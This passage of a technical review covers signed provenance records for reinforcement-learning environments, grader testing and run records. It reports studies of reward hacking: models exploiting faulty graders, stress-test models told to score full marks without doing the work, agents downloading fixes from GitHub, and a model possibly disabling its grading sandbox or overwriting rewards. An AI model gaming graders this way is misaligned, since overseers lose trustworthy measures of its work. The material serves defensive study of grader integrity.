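Many teams already log their training runs with an experiment tracker such as MLflow, which stores the settings and results of each run. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns these logs into SPDX 3.0 records. The tool copies hyperparameters and metrics directly from MLflow, and a language model fills in the descriptive fields from the training scripts and documentation. The model can run on the company's own machines, which keeps private code in-house.

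Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen with an 8-billion-parameter language model on eight open-source projects, including an X-ray classifier and an air-quality predictor. They rated 59% of the 124 generated fields perfect and 32% good, meaning only minor details were missing. The remaining fields, about 11, had large gaps or false statements. Copied fields were consistently perfect. In the fields it wrote, the model sometimes invented details or lost context when it had to read a long file in pieces. The researchers rated their own tool's output and had added the MLflow logging to the projects themselves, so results on a company's untidy logs could be worse.

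SPDX has only a free-text field for repo-repair's reward formula, and AIGen is least reliable with free text. Its language model could probably find the weights 0.8 and 0.2 in the training script. But if engineers used a command to lower the test weight to 0.7 in the third week, the script would still contain 0.8, and the record would include a plausible but false sentence. Logging each change to MLflow would avoid this, because AIGen could then copy the number. AIGen also has no signing step, so a lab would have to add one.

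### Carrying claims from one component to another

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) focuses on linking the records, since one organisation may own the data, another may train the model and a third may run it. It defines a signed object for each dataset, piece of code, configuration and set of weights. The object for a trained system refers to its datasets and training code by digest, and the object for the weights refers back to the trained system.

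If someone finds a vulnerability in a library that the training code uses, software can follow the links from the library to the training code, then to the trained system, its weights and every product that runs them. The same links could connect a claim about repo-repair's tasks, such as "passed a scan for poisoned prompts", to checkpoint 900. The claim would still cover only the tasks, and a checkpoint trained on clean tasks may have learned from a faulty grader.

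Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four uses, but they took no measurements. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CycloneDX, which they say has no explicit way to model workflows, although its formulations have included workflows since 2023. They also list the detection of data poisoning as a strength of TAIBOM, but a signed digest can detect only changes made to the data after signing.

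The paper leaves open how much detail to record about checkpoints and how to withdraw claims when a component turns out to be compromised. For very large datasets, it suggests signing the digests of a sample of blocks. That would be risky for task data, because a random sample of 1% of the blocks has a 99% chance of missing a change to one hidden test, and an attacker who knows which blocks are in the sample can avoid them.

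### What trusted hardware adds

In all of these designs, a reader has to trust whoever runs the machines. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces that dependence by running software in a protected area of a computer, often a whole virtual machine, whose memory the rest of the computer can't read or alter. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a digest of the software inside, called a measurement. The software can later request a report that combines this measurement with digests of its inputs and outputs. The report is signed with a key the software can't access. A reader checks the signature using the hardware maker's certificate and compares the measurement with one computed from the published code.

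*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel Labs that signs records during training. A helper program runs beside the training job, hashes the datasets, checkpoints and settings, and signs a record with a key generated in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Each record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, which links the deployed model back to the original data. The records go into an append-only log so that nobody can replace one unnoticed. When the researchers fine-tuned a BERT language model and a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, training took less than 8% longer, mainly because of writing the records. They describe these performance tests as preliminary. Atlas uses C2PA, a format designed for tracing photos and videos, so a lab that keeps SPDX or CycloneDX records would have to convert them.

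Suppose a lab runs repo-repair's grader in a TEE. The report would be strong evidence that the TEE started with grader 91ab and that the grader's output for a particular attempt was a reward of 0.8. It would not be evidence that the attempt deserved 0.8, because the report would be equally valid whether or not the grader was correct, and grader 91ab counts crashes as passes.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues used a trusted execution environment to prove that an AI agent's replies had passed through a particular safety filter. In 210 simulated attacks, they altered the filter's code, the signed report or the reply, and the checks caught every alteration. But the filter missed 46% of the unsafe content in their test. They therefore warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

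Their design could also extend hardware evidence to part of what repo-repair's judge model does. The measured code specifies which outside services it calls and can check their certificates, so a report could show that the grader contacted the right provider, but not which model the provider used to answer.

### Inputs that arrive during the run

None of the evaluations of these five tools included reinforcement learning. Radanliev and colleagues mention reinforcement learning agents in their introduction as a reason records must handle changing components, but didn't test any.

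| Tool | Who signs | Tested on | Main gap on repo-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The training platform | Small TensorFlow models | Rollouts and rewards created after the job starts |
| aibom-toolkit | The recording pipeline | XGBoost and other data analysis | Sandboxes and graders on other machines |
| AIGen | Nobody | Eight open-source projects | Anything missing from the logs and scripts |
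| TAIBOM | Suppliers of the components | No measurements | No object for a grader or a rollout |
| Atlas | A key generated in the TEE | Fine-tuning two language models | GPU work, and training on several machines |

Rollouts appear only during the run, unlike an ordinary training dataset, which exists before the job starts. A tool that hashes files only at the start and end would record repo-repair's tasks and the final weights but none of the 460,800 rollouts in the earlier example.

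Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, identify a related weakness in Atlas. It hashes whole files, so someone who controls the storage could alter a training example after the tool hashes the file and before the training program reads it. PAL\*M instead hashes each example as the program reads it, inside a TEE that also covers the GPU. It multiplies the results together, where h turns an example into a large number and q is a large prime:

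combined digest = h(example 1) × h(example 2) × h(example 3) × … (mod q)

The product of the numbers doesn't depend on their order, so the program can draw examples in random order and still get the expected value. Each example also includes its position in the dataset, so an attacker can't swap in another example from the same dataset without changing the result.

PAL\*M added 5.6% to the training time of GPT-2, a small language model, and at most 2.3% to the fine-tuning time of three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per example. At that rate, hashing all of repo-repair's rollouts would take about 18 minutes of computing time over the whole run, and probably somewhat more because rollouts tend to be longer than the test examples. The time hashing takes is therefore no reason to leave rollouts out of the record.

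A product of digests doesn't record when the model saw each rollout, and in reinforcement learning the order affects later training. A hash chain records the order because each entry includes the digest of the one before. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) uses a hash chain for reinforcement learning, with an entry for every step in the environment and every update to the model. A checker can repeat each step from its recorded seed and action, and compare the resulting state and reward with the log. On repo-repair, this could confirm T for most attempts but not J, because the judge model may give a different score the second time. According to the paper, its audit doesn't certify the original training process.

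Teams can fix some of the inputs in advance. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes training a coding agent with reinforcement learning on tasks listed in a frozen manifest, which the compared methods used in the same order. A record of such a run needs to list only departures from the schedule. This wouldn't work for a training program that chooses each task based on the model's performance so far.

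### Rollouts on many machines

Atlas and PAL\*M both leave training across several machines to future work. In repo-repair, the trainer could run in a TEE and prove which rollouts it received, but not that repo-repair produced them. Someone with access to one of the rollout machines could send a made-up rollout with a reward of 0.9. To prevent this, each rollout machine would have to sign its rollouts, along with digests of the image, grader and model weights it used, and the trainer would have to reject any rollout without a valid signature.

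The performance overhead of protecting all those machines is only partly known. PAL\*M's percentages leave out the overhead of the TEE itself, because the comparison runs also used one. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured that overhead on one server with eight GPUs. Training with 16-bit numbers took 10% to 13% longer. Text generation, which produces the language model's side of a rollout, slowed by 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with standard settings.

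The measurements don't cover transfers between servers, which could be the larger problem. On this hardware, the protection stops a GPU from sending data straight to the network, so the data has to pass through the CPU over an encrypted link at about 10 gigabytes per second. The trainer repeatedly sends out new weights, which take up 212 gigabytes for a 106-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. Sending them over one GPU's link would take about 21 seconds, or about 3 seconds if eight GPUs shared the work, not counting network delay.

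A lab could avoid much of this overhead by protecting only part of the system. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a small trusted core that keeps the model's state, leaves the heavy calculations to unprotected GPUs and recomputes a random sample of their results. For repo-repair, the grader is the obvious part to protect. Running hidden tests needs only a CPU, so the grader would fit in a TEE without a GPU. Hardware evidence would then cover every reward, even if the machines generating the attempts were unprotected.

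### Graders that run the model's code

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the grader from outside interference but doesn't separate the programs inside it from one another. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing attestation reports describe the software at startup, so later changes inside the TEE go undetected. Repo-repair's grader would start with the correct measurement and then run the hidden tests on code that the model wrote. If that code replaced the test runner or overwrote the reward in memory, the hardware would sign a report containing the expected measurement and the false reward.

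The EVOLVE system adds a check before most of a program's writes to memory and before function calls whose destination isn't fixed in advance. If anything other than the requested operation alters the output, the signed report marks the result as invalid. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. Those tests ran finished models rather than training them. Developers have to compile the checks into the program beforehand, which is awkward when the model writes new code in every rollout.

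Jin and colleagues suggest a simpler rule of allowing only text that can't execute into the TEE after the measurement. Repo-repair can't follow this rule because it has to run the model's code. A lab that scores attempts in a fresh container could keep that container outside the TEE and send in only the test results, from which the TEE would compute and sign the reward. This protects the signing key and the records of other rollouts, but not T. The coding-agent setup in *Train What You Deploy* adds the hidden tests only after the model has finished, so the model can't read or edit them beforehand. However, anything the model left in the sandbox could still interfere when the tests run.

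## Attesting that a grader was tested

A signed record can establish a grader's integrity, meaning that the lab is running the released file. A grader with integrity can still be incorrect, giving high rewards to bad answers or low rewards to good ones. Grader 91ab, which counts crashed test runs as passes, could have a matching digest, level 3 provenance and a hardware report for every rollout, and training with it would still reward the model for crashing the tests. To get evidence of correctness, someone has to run the grader on answers of known quality and sign the result.

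### Altered, malicious and defective graders

A grader may reward wrong answers because an intruder altered it, an authorised author sabotaged it, or an honest author made a mistake.

| Cause | Digest and provenance | Record of source review | Test on known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder alters the released grader | Expose the change | Little help, since the change came after the review | Helps if the lab tests the copy it received |
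| Authorised author adds a harmful rule | Match, but help trace the source | Helps if a reviewer understood the rule | Helps if the author didn't know the test answers |
| Honest author makes a mistake | Match | Helps if a reviewer noticed the mistake | Most useful, for the kinds of answer tested |

Malicious code can have valid provenance, as it did in the TanStack attack, so a lab worried about a malicious author also needs a record of the code's review. According to autogov's *predicate* (2026), neither in-toto nor SLSA has a standard predicate for such a record. autogov, a tool that generates attestations for projects on GitHub, defines its own. This predicate records how many people approved a change, excluding the author, bots and anyone who approved only an earlier version. It also records whether the project kept its review rules on throughout a given period.

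A malicious author can prepare for a test, just as they can for a review. If they know which wrong answers the lab will use, they can write a grader that rejects those but accepts other wrong answers. The lab should choose the test answers itself and keep them private, publishing at most their digest.

### How much harm defects do

Accidental defects in a grader sometimes do very little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python exercises, using either the original tests (about three per exercise), which accept some wrong programs, or a stricter set (about 105 per exercise). Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and threshold before seeing the results, and trained with each set from five random seeds, for 400 steps per seed.

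Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. But on 292 held-out tasks, the model trained with the stricter tests did only 0.20 points better. The upper confidence limit for that difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. This is probably because the model didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the share of rewards going to wrong programs didn't grow during training. Two other small models gave similar results. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer runs.

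The study also found a way to locate weak tests before training that takes little compute. Zhang sampled 16 answers per exercise from the untrained model and measured the share of answers passing the original tests that failed the stricter ones. This score predicted fairly well which exercises would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). On the exercises it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts failed the stricter tests, against 2.1% on the others. The same audit of repo-repair would take 16,000 attempts, about 3.5% of the 460,800 in the earlier training example, but the lab would first need a stricter set of tests.

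Stricter tests can be wrong too. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed stricter tests and confirmed only 47.57% as wrong. In many of the other cases the tests were at fault, such as by rejecting correct code or using inputs that the exercise didn't allow. A lab that uses software to label repo-repair's wrong answers should therefore have people check the labels.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compared an exact grader with seven kinds of degraded copy and found that some defects did much more damage than others. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and the exact grader could compute which factors mattered. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731.

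| Grader used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| One access rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited factors | 0.865 |
| Similar factors treated as the same | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Random errors in 15% of factors | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Only the allow-or-block decision counts | 0.714 |
| No penalty for irrelevant factors | 0.692 |
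| Any sufficient set of factors counts | 0.667 and 0.639 |

(Two numbers mean two runs.)

With the grader in the last row, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant factors. In one run, that grader scored the final explanations at 0.940 when their true score was 0.667. The grader that checked only the decision gave almost every attempt full marks, so 137 of 150 training steps had no effect on the model.

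The grader with a missing rule scored answers far too low but mostly ranked them correctly, and training with it did no measurable harm. The researchers had measured beforehand how often each grader preferred the worse of two answers. This rate, combined with whether the grader was too lenient and how often it gave every attempt the same score, predicted the kind of damage better than the average scoring error did, but it didn't reliably predict the amount. The grader in the last row lowered the model's performance by about 0.22 in the original experiment but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten replication runs, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

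*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow training. In one study it cites, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.85% with correct rewards. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much worse. In another study, the grader accepted any answer containing a particular word, and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound grader. This would explain why Zhang's weak tests, which offered no such simple trigger, did so little harm. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

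A lab should keep the wrong answers its grader accepted as well as count them, because three unrelated errors are probably less dangerous than three that share a feature the model could learn to produce.

### Hardening a grader against attack

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looked for such weaknesses by telling three leading models to get full marks without doing the work. The models couldn't see the graders' code. Across 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, they succeeded on 409 (22%), including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A language model decided which successes were cheating, and the researchers found no errors when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand.

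In their remedy, the system first copies only the expected output files into a new sandbox and grades them there, so the model can't tamper with the grader directly. Then one program attacks the grader and another repairs it, for up to 15 rounds. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did this work on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the researchers then tested the graders with stronger models. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.

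| Share of attempts | Original | Separate sandbox | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, grader's code hidden | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Successful attacks, grader's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation helped a lot when the attacker couldn't see the code, but hardly at all when it could. Even after the repairs, most attacks succeeded if the attacker could read the grader. A record that a grader "resisted attack" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the attacking model, what that model could see and how many attempts it had. Zeng and colleagues didn't train any models with the repaired graders, so the effect of the repairs on training is unknown.

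Repairs can also make a grader reject good work. When the researchers removed the checks that prevented this, the pass rate for honest attempts fell to 71.2%. In one case, a grader with a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a legitimate new one, so a single reference solution is a weak test of whether a grader accepts correct answers.

### A signed test result for repo-repair

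A basic test of repo-repair's grader could have three parts:

- Every task's reference solution must score 1. This catches hidden tests that reject a correct fix. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of replacement tests written by a language model had this fault.
- An empty answer, which leaves the repository unchanged, must score 0 on every task.
- The grader scores 300 answers that people have confirmed are wrong, and the share it accepts is the measured false-positive rate.

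These scores refer to T, not to the full reward, which also includes the judge model's score.

The lab can record the outcome with in-toto's test-result predicate. The digest of the answer set and the test names below are invented.

```json
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement v1>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "repo-repair grader",
      "digest": { "sha256": "d82f..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<in-toto test result v0.1>",
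  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
      { "name": "known answers and labels",
        "digest": { "sha256": "5ac1..." } },
      { "name": "repo-repair tasks",
        "digest": { "sha256": "60c9..." } },
      { "name": "repo-repair image",
        "digest": { "sha256": "3fa2..." } }
    ],
    "url": "<full test report>",
    "passedTests": [
      "reference-solutions-score-1",
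      "empty-answers-score-0",
      "false-positive-upper-limit-below-3-percent"
    ],
    "warnedTests": [],
    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

The result can be PASSED, WARNED or FAILED. autogov can generate this predicate from JUnit XML, a common format for test reports, so the lab could write the three checks as ordinary software tests.

The subject's digest covers the grader script but not the hidden tests or the program that runs them, and a fault in either could change T. The configuration therefore lists the tasks and the image with their digests, which the lab's acceptance rule has to compare as well as the grader's. The rule should also require all three test names, because a tester who ran only the empty-answer check could still write PASSED.

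The predicate has no field for a rate or an interval. In the example, the third test's name contains the limit, and the measured rate is in the linked report. Someone could replace that report later, so the lab should also sign the report's digest, for example with in-toto's Reference predicate.

### Three false positives in 300

Suppose the grader accepts 3 of the 300 wrong answers. The measured rate is 3 ÷ 300 = 1%, but another 300 answers might have produced one false positive or six. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The exact binomial method finds its two ends separately:

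- upper end: the rate at which 3 or fewer false positives would occur 2.5% of the time, about 2.9%
- lower end: the rate at which 3 or more would occur 2.5% of the time, about 0.2%

The interval depends heavily on the number of answers tested.

| Wrong answers tested | Accepted | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 11.6% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
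| 3,000 | 30 | 1% | 0.7% to 1.4% |

A perfect result on a small sample is therefore weak evidence. Some of Zhang's exercises had no false positives in the audit before training but produced many during training. On one of them, only four answers had passed the original tests, and finding no errors in four answers is compatible with a true error rate as high as 60%.

The calculation is valid only if the answers are independent. They aren't if many come from the same task, because one weak hidden test may accept them all. In Zhang's check of 2,821 programs, treating each program as independent would give an interval of about 46%–49% for the share that was genuinely wrong. Allowing for similar programs from the same exercise widened the interval to 36.4%–60.5%. The repo-repair team should draw its 300 answers from 300 randomly chosen tasks. Three false positives would then suggest that about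 10 of the 1,000 tasks accept a wrong answer of this kind, though the number could be from 2 to 29.

Wrongly accepting even 1% of incorrect attempts can have a large effect on hard tasks. If the model fixes only 20 bugs in 1,000 attempts, the other 980 attempts are wrong, and the grader accepts about 10 of them. A third of the accepted attempts (T = 1) would then be wrong.

The mix of wrong answers matters as much as the number. If none of the 300 crashed the test run, the faulty grader 91ab would accept 1% of them, the same as the sound grader. If 30 of them did, 91ab would accept those 30 as well as the original three, and its measured rate would be 11%.

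### When the result stops applying

The attestation applies only to grader d82f with those tasks, that image and those answers. If the team corrects one line of the grader, it needs to test the grader again. Retesting takes little work because the team can reuse the labelled answers, but an author who sees the failures each time may fix only those. Replacing some of the answers for each release reduces this risk.

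A stronger model may write kinds of wrong answers that the grader was never tested on. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that worked without reference answers and correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on answers from the model being trained, at the start and end of training, and reporting an interval and the grader's version. For repo-repair, people could label a random sample of answers from a late checkpoint, and the lab could sign a second result for the same grader.

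The judge model needs its own test, because only its scores guide training on tasks where every attempt fails. The lab could give the judge pairs of fixes of known quality and count how often it rates the worse one higher. But the provider may change the judge without notice, so the lab would have to repeat the test throughout the training run. It would also have to put the date of each test in the signed report, because the test-result predicate has no field for it. Even daily tests would miss a change that the provider made and reversed between tests.

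## Linking environment records to training runs and checkpoints

To find the models that a bad grader affected, a lab needs to complete the manifest with a run record, which lists the checkpoints from a training run and the environment versions the run used at each step. The signed test result for grader d82f, the bill of materials and the provenance of repo-repair's image don't identify any model trained with that grader.

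### Four records joined by digests

A guest post by in-toto's maintainers, published by SLSA (2023), gives a worked example for an ordinary program. It has separate attestations for checking out the source, reviewing it, testing it, building the program, tracing the build and describing the compiler settings. Each attestation identifies the same commit or finished program by its digest, so they don't need a master document to link them.

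The manifest for repo-repair works the same way and needs four records.

| Record | What it covers | Who signs it | Digests that connect it to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOM | Contents of one environment version | The repo-repair team | Image, grader, tasks, sandbox configuration |
| SLSA provenance | How the builder made the image | The builder | Image |
| Test result | The grader's scores on known answers | The testers | Grader, tasks, image |
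| Run record | Checkpoints and the environment versions behind them | The training platform | BOM, checkpoints |

The BOM is a file, so its own digest can identify the whole environment version. Approving the grader, image and tasks separately would be riskier, because someone could combine an approved grader with tasks from another approved version, and that combination may be untested.

The examples below use two environment versions with the same tasks and different graders. Grader 1.4 wrongly counts crashes as passes, though nobody knows this when training starts. It passed its test because none of the 300 wrong answers crashed the test run.

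| | Version with grader 1.3 | Version with grader 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| BOM | 6e10 | c85b |
| Grader | d82f | 91ab |
| Image | 3fa2 | 7d1e |
| Tasks | 60c9 | 60c9 |

SLSA recommends keeping related attestations in one file, with one attestation per line. Its recommendation on where to store and how to find them is still "TBD", so the lab needs its own index that maps digests to records.

### The run record

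If the lab treats training as a build, it can write the run record as SLSA build provenance, and existing tools can read most of it. The record below covers run 27, an imaginary run of 1,000 steps that saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The comments mark names and types invented for this example, and all other field names are standard.

```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement v1>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "step-0100",              // invented naming scheme
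      "digest": { "sha256": "1f6a..." } },
    // ... eight more checkpoints ...
    { "name": "step-1000",
      "digest": { "sha256": "e92c..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<SLSA provenance v1>",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "<RL training run>",  // invented type
      "externalParameters": {
        "config": "run-27.yaml",         // invented
        "sampling": "uniform, 64 distinct tasks per step",  // invented
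        "changes": [                     // invented
          { "afterStep": 400, "note": "grader 1.4 replaces 1.3" } ]
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "training code",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "52be..." } },
        { "name": "starting weights",
          "digest": { "sha256": "a07d..." } },
        { "name": "repo-repair BOM, grader 1.3",
          "digest": { "sha256": "6e10..." },
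          "annotations": {               // invented keys
            "firstStep": 1, "lastStep": 400 } },
        { "name": "repo-repair BOM, grader 1.4",
          "digest": { "sha256": "c85b..." },
          "annotations": {
            "firstStep": 401, "lastStep": 1000 } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "<training platform>" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": "run-27" },
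      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "task draws", "digest": { "sha256": "70c3..." } },
        { "name": "rollouts", "digest": { "sha256": "d5f8..." } },
        { "name": "judge answers", "digest": { "sha256": "2e94..." } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The step numbers are in the annotations field, where in-toto allows any structured data. A tool that can't interpret them would wrongly treat all ten checkpoints as depending on both graders, which errs on the side of caution. Under a similar SLSA rule, ignoring a field that people add to its provenance should never turn a rejection into an acceptance. An annotation such as "withdrawn: true" would break this rule, because a tool that skipped it would accept an environment that the lab had withdrawn.

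The change of grader also appears under externalParameters, so a tool that can't interpret it should reject the record instead of ignoring the change. The byproducts are the rollouts, the judge's answers and the list of drawn tasks, which would be hard to reproduce.

The platform should sign an updated record each time it saves a checkpoint. If it waited until the run ended, a crash at step 950 would leave nine checkpoints without a record.

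### Recording what the run loaded

A training record should link each environment version to the steps that used it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a sensible list of what a reproducible experiment should record, including the code commit, seeds, checkpoints, raw logs and "environment version", but an environment may have several versions in one run. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments. During the run, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, changed the shared sandbox and agent software, and added new environments. Without step numbers, a record of that run would be close to useless for finding out which checkpoints had trained with which fault.

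The values also have to come from the files the run loaded. In *LocusRL* (2026), which studies language models playing competitive games, the software took the environment's commit from a setting on the machine and used a fixed default if nobody had set it. Some checkpoints had one commit recorded for training and another for evaluation, and it was impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the software had differed. The researchers had to evaluate the checkpoints again in a common setup to rule out an effect on the results. Repo-repair's training job should compute each digest from the bytes it loads and stop if it can't.

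Looking up the versions afterwards may not work either. For *BAPR* (2026), a study of simulated robot control, researchers later inspected the machines that had run their experiments and found that they had different releases of the physics simulator. They hadn't saved the version numbers during training, so they couldn't tell whether the experiments had used those releases. This uncertainty still affects one of their main comparisons.

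### The check before loading

Suppose run 27 uses 500 machines to generate and score rollouts. Having each one examine every attestation would be wasteful, so one checking service does the work before the run starts:

1. It hashes the image, grader, tasks and sandbox configuration, and compares the digests with the BOM.
2. It verifies the signatures on the BOM, the provenance and the test result, using keys the lab chose in advance.
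3. It confirms that the provenance covers image 3fa2, and that the test result covers grader d82f with the same tasks and image.
4. It applies the acceptance rule, which requires a trusted builder, the expected repository and build settings, and all three grader tests.
5. It signs a verification summary.

The summary is itself an in-toto attestation, in a format defined by SLSA. This one is for the version with grader 1.3.

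```json
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement v1>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "repo-repair BOM, grader 1.3",
      "digest": { "sha256": "6e10..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<SLSA verification summary v1>",
  "predicate": {
    "verifier": { "id": "<lab's checking service>" },
    "timeVerified": "2026-11-02T08:15:00Z",
    "resourceUri": "<registry address of repo-repair>",
    "policy": {
      "uri": "<acceptance rule 12>",
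      "digest": { "sha256": "4b7f..." } },
    "inputAttestations": [
      { "uri": "<provenance>", "digest": { "sha256": "93aa..." } },
      { "uri": "<test result>", "digest": { "sha256": "c61d..." } }
    ],
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": [ "LAB_ENVIRONMENT_ACCEPTED" ]
  }
}
```

Here "verifier" means the service that did the checking, and "policy" means the acceptance rule. The last field can hold SLSA levels or a lab's own labels, which must not start with "SLSA_". The example uses the lab's own label because its subject is the BOM, while the builder's SLSA level applies to the image.

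Each machine then has to check the summary's signature, subject digest, predicate type, registry address, result and level, and whether the named service matches the key. It also has to compare the digests of its own copies of the image, grader and tasks with those in the BOM, because the summary describes the version the service examined and the machine could have received something else.

None of the seven checks covers the date or the version of the acceptance rule. Once the lab learns that grader 91ab is faulty, it will add its digest to a list of banned graders, but a summary signed the week before would still pass. SLSA lets consumers check extra fields, so each machine should compare the rule's digest in the summary with that of the current rule and request a new summary if they differ.

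Tools fill in the format differently. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes summaries from the company's checking tool, Macaron, that contain the full text of the rule and an empty list of levels. Including the text helps an investigator who reads the summary a year later, when the link to the rule may no longer work. But a machine that requires a level in the list would reject every summary from Macaron.

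Vendors could use summaries to keep their methods private. An outside checker could examine repo-repair's provenance and test results, and give customers only the summary. The customers would then depend on the checker, and SLSA warns that a summary gives no protection if the checker is compromised. Inside the lab, anyone who stole the checking service's key could likewise approve a malicious environment for all 500 machines, so the people who run the training jobs shouldn't hold that key.

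### When a check fails

SLSA notes that finding a failed check is of limited use unless a person or system acts on it. The right response depends on what failed.

| What failed | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One machine's image has the wrong digest | A damaged download, or tampering with that machine | Remove the machine from the run and keep its disk |
| Every machine's image has the wrong digest | Someone replaced the image, or the BOM is wrong | Stop loading the environment |
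| The test result is missing | The team skipped the test, or someone deleted the result | Wait for a signed result |
| The summary uses an old acceptance rule | The rule changed after approval | Check the environment again |

If the lab continues without repo-repair, the model trains on a different mixture of tasks, so the run record should include the gap.

A failure after the model has started work needs more care. Zarov and colleagues considered stopping a session with an error whenever the sandbox for submitted programs failed to start, but rejected the idea because the model could disable the sandbox on purpose to avoid being graded. They decided to record the failure alongside the result and let grading continue. For repo-repair, a failed check before a rollout should stop it, but a failed check afterwards shouldn't simply discard the attempt, because the model might learn to cause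 failures whenever it expected a low reward.

The check before loading also can't detect changes that the model makes during a rollout. Zarov and colleagues look for these changes by listing the toolchain and the files to be graded, with the time each last changed, and comparing the list with one made at setup. They repeat the comparison after grading and before giving credit. The model can rewrite almost any file in the sandbox and fake a file's modification time, but it can't fake the separate change time that the system keeps.

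### Replacing a grader during a run

After checkpoint 400, the team replaces grader 1.3 with 1.4. The new version needs its own BOM, provenance, test result and summary, which the team can prepare while the old version is running.

It is hard to decide which step counts as the first with the new grader. Rollouts can take hours, and Zarov and colleagues let unfinished ones continue while the model's weights change. In run 27, an attempt that began at step 398 might be scored by grader 1.3 and reach the trainer at step 402, so both graders would contribute to the same update. It would be worse if a few machines switched early, because a reward from grader 1.4 could then enter update 399 and influence checkpoint 400.

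The record should count a grader as active in every update that uses one of its rewards. Each rollout needs to include the digest of the grader that scored it, so that the platform can work out the first and last training steps in which each grader was active. Alternatively, the lab can let all the old rollouts finish before it switches graders. This leaves some hardware idle, but no update then mixes rewards from the old and new graders.

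A patch can also lead the model to a different exploit. In OpenSWE, one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, the model could find a bug's fix in the Git history. They removed the history, but in a later audit, 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. A patched environment therefore needs another audit soon after the switch. Zarov and colleagues ran a round of audits every one to three days.

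### Finding the affected checkpoints

Two weeks after run 27 ends, someone discovers that grader 1.4 rewards crashes. An investigator searches the BOMs for the grader's digest, 91ab, and finds it in c85b. The run records show that run 27 first used c85b at step 401. Each checkpoint contains the effects of all earlier updates, so every checkpoint saved after step 401 or any later step is affected.

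| Checkpoint | Updates with grader 1.3 | Updates with grader 1.4 | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 400 | All | 0 | No |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | Yes |
| 600 | 400 | 200 | Yes |
| 700 | 400 | 300 | Yes |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | Yes |
| 900 | 400 | 500 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 400 | 600 | Yes |

If 1.3 had been the faulty one, all ten checkpoints would be affected, including those saved after the team replaced it.

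The investigator then has to look for models derived from these six checkpoints. If run 31 started from checkpoint 700, its record lists that checkpoint's digest among its inputs, so every checkpoint from run 31 is affected too. The investigator repeats the search with the new checkpoints until there are no more to find.

Checkpoint 600 might have generated the training examples for a smaller model, or checkpoint 1,000 might have become the judge in another environment. These connections are easier to miss than a shared starting point, and the search will find the models involved only if the records for the examples and the judge identify the checkpoint. A lab should probably treat these models as possibly affected and test them, since a model trained on another model's answers may or may not pick up the habit.

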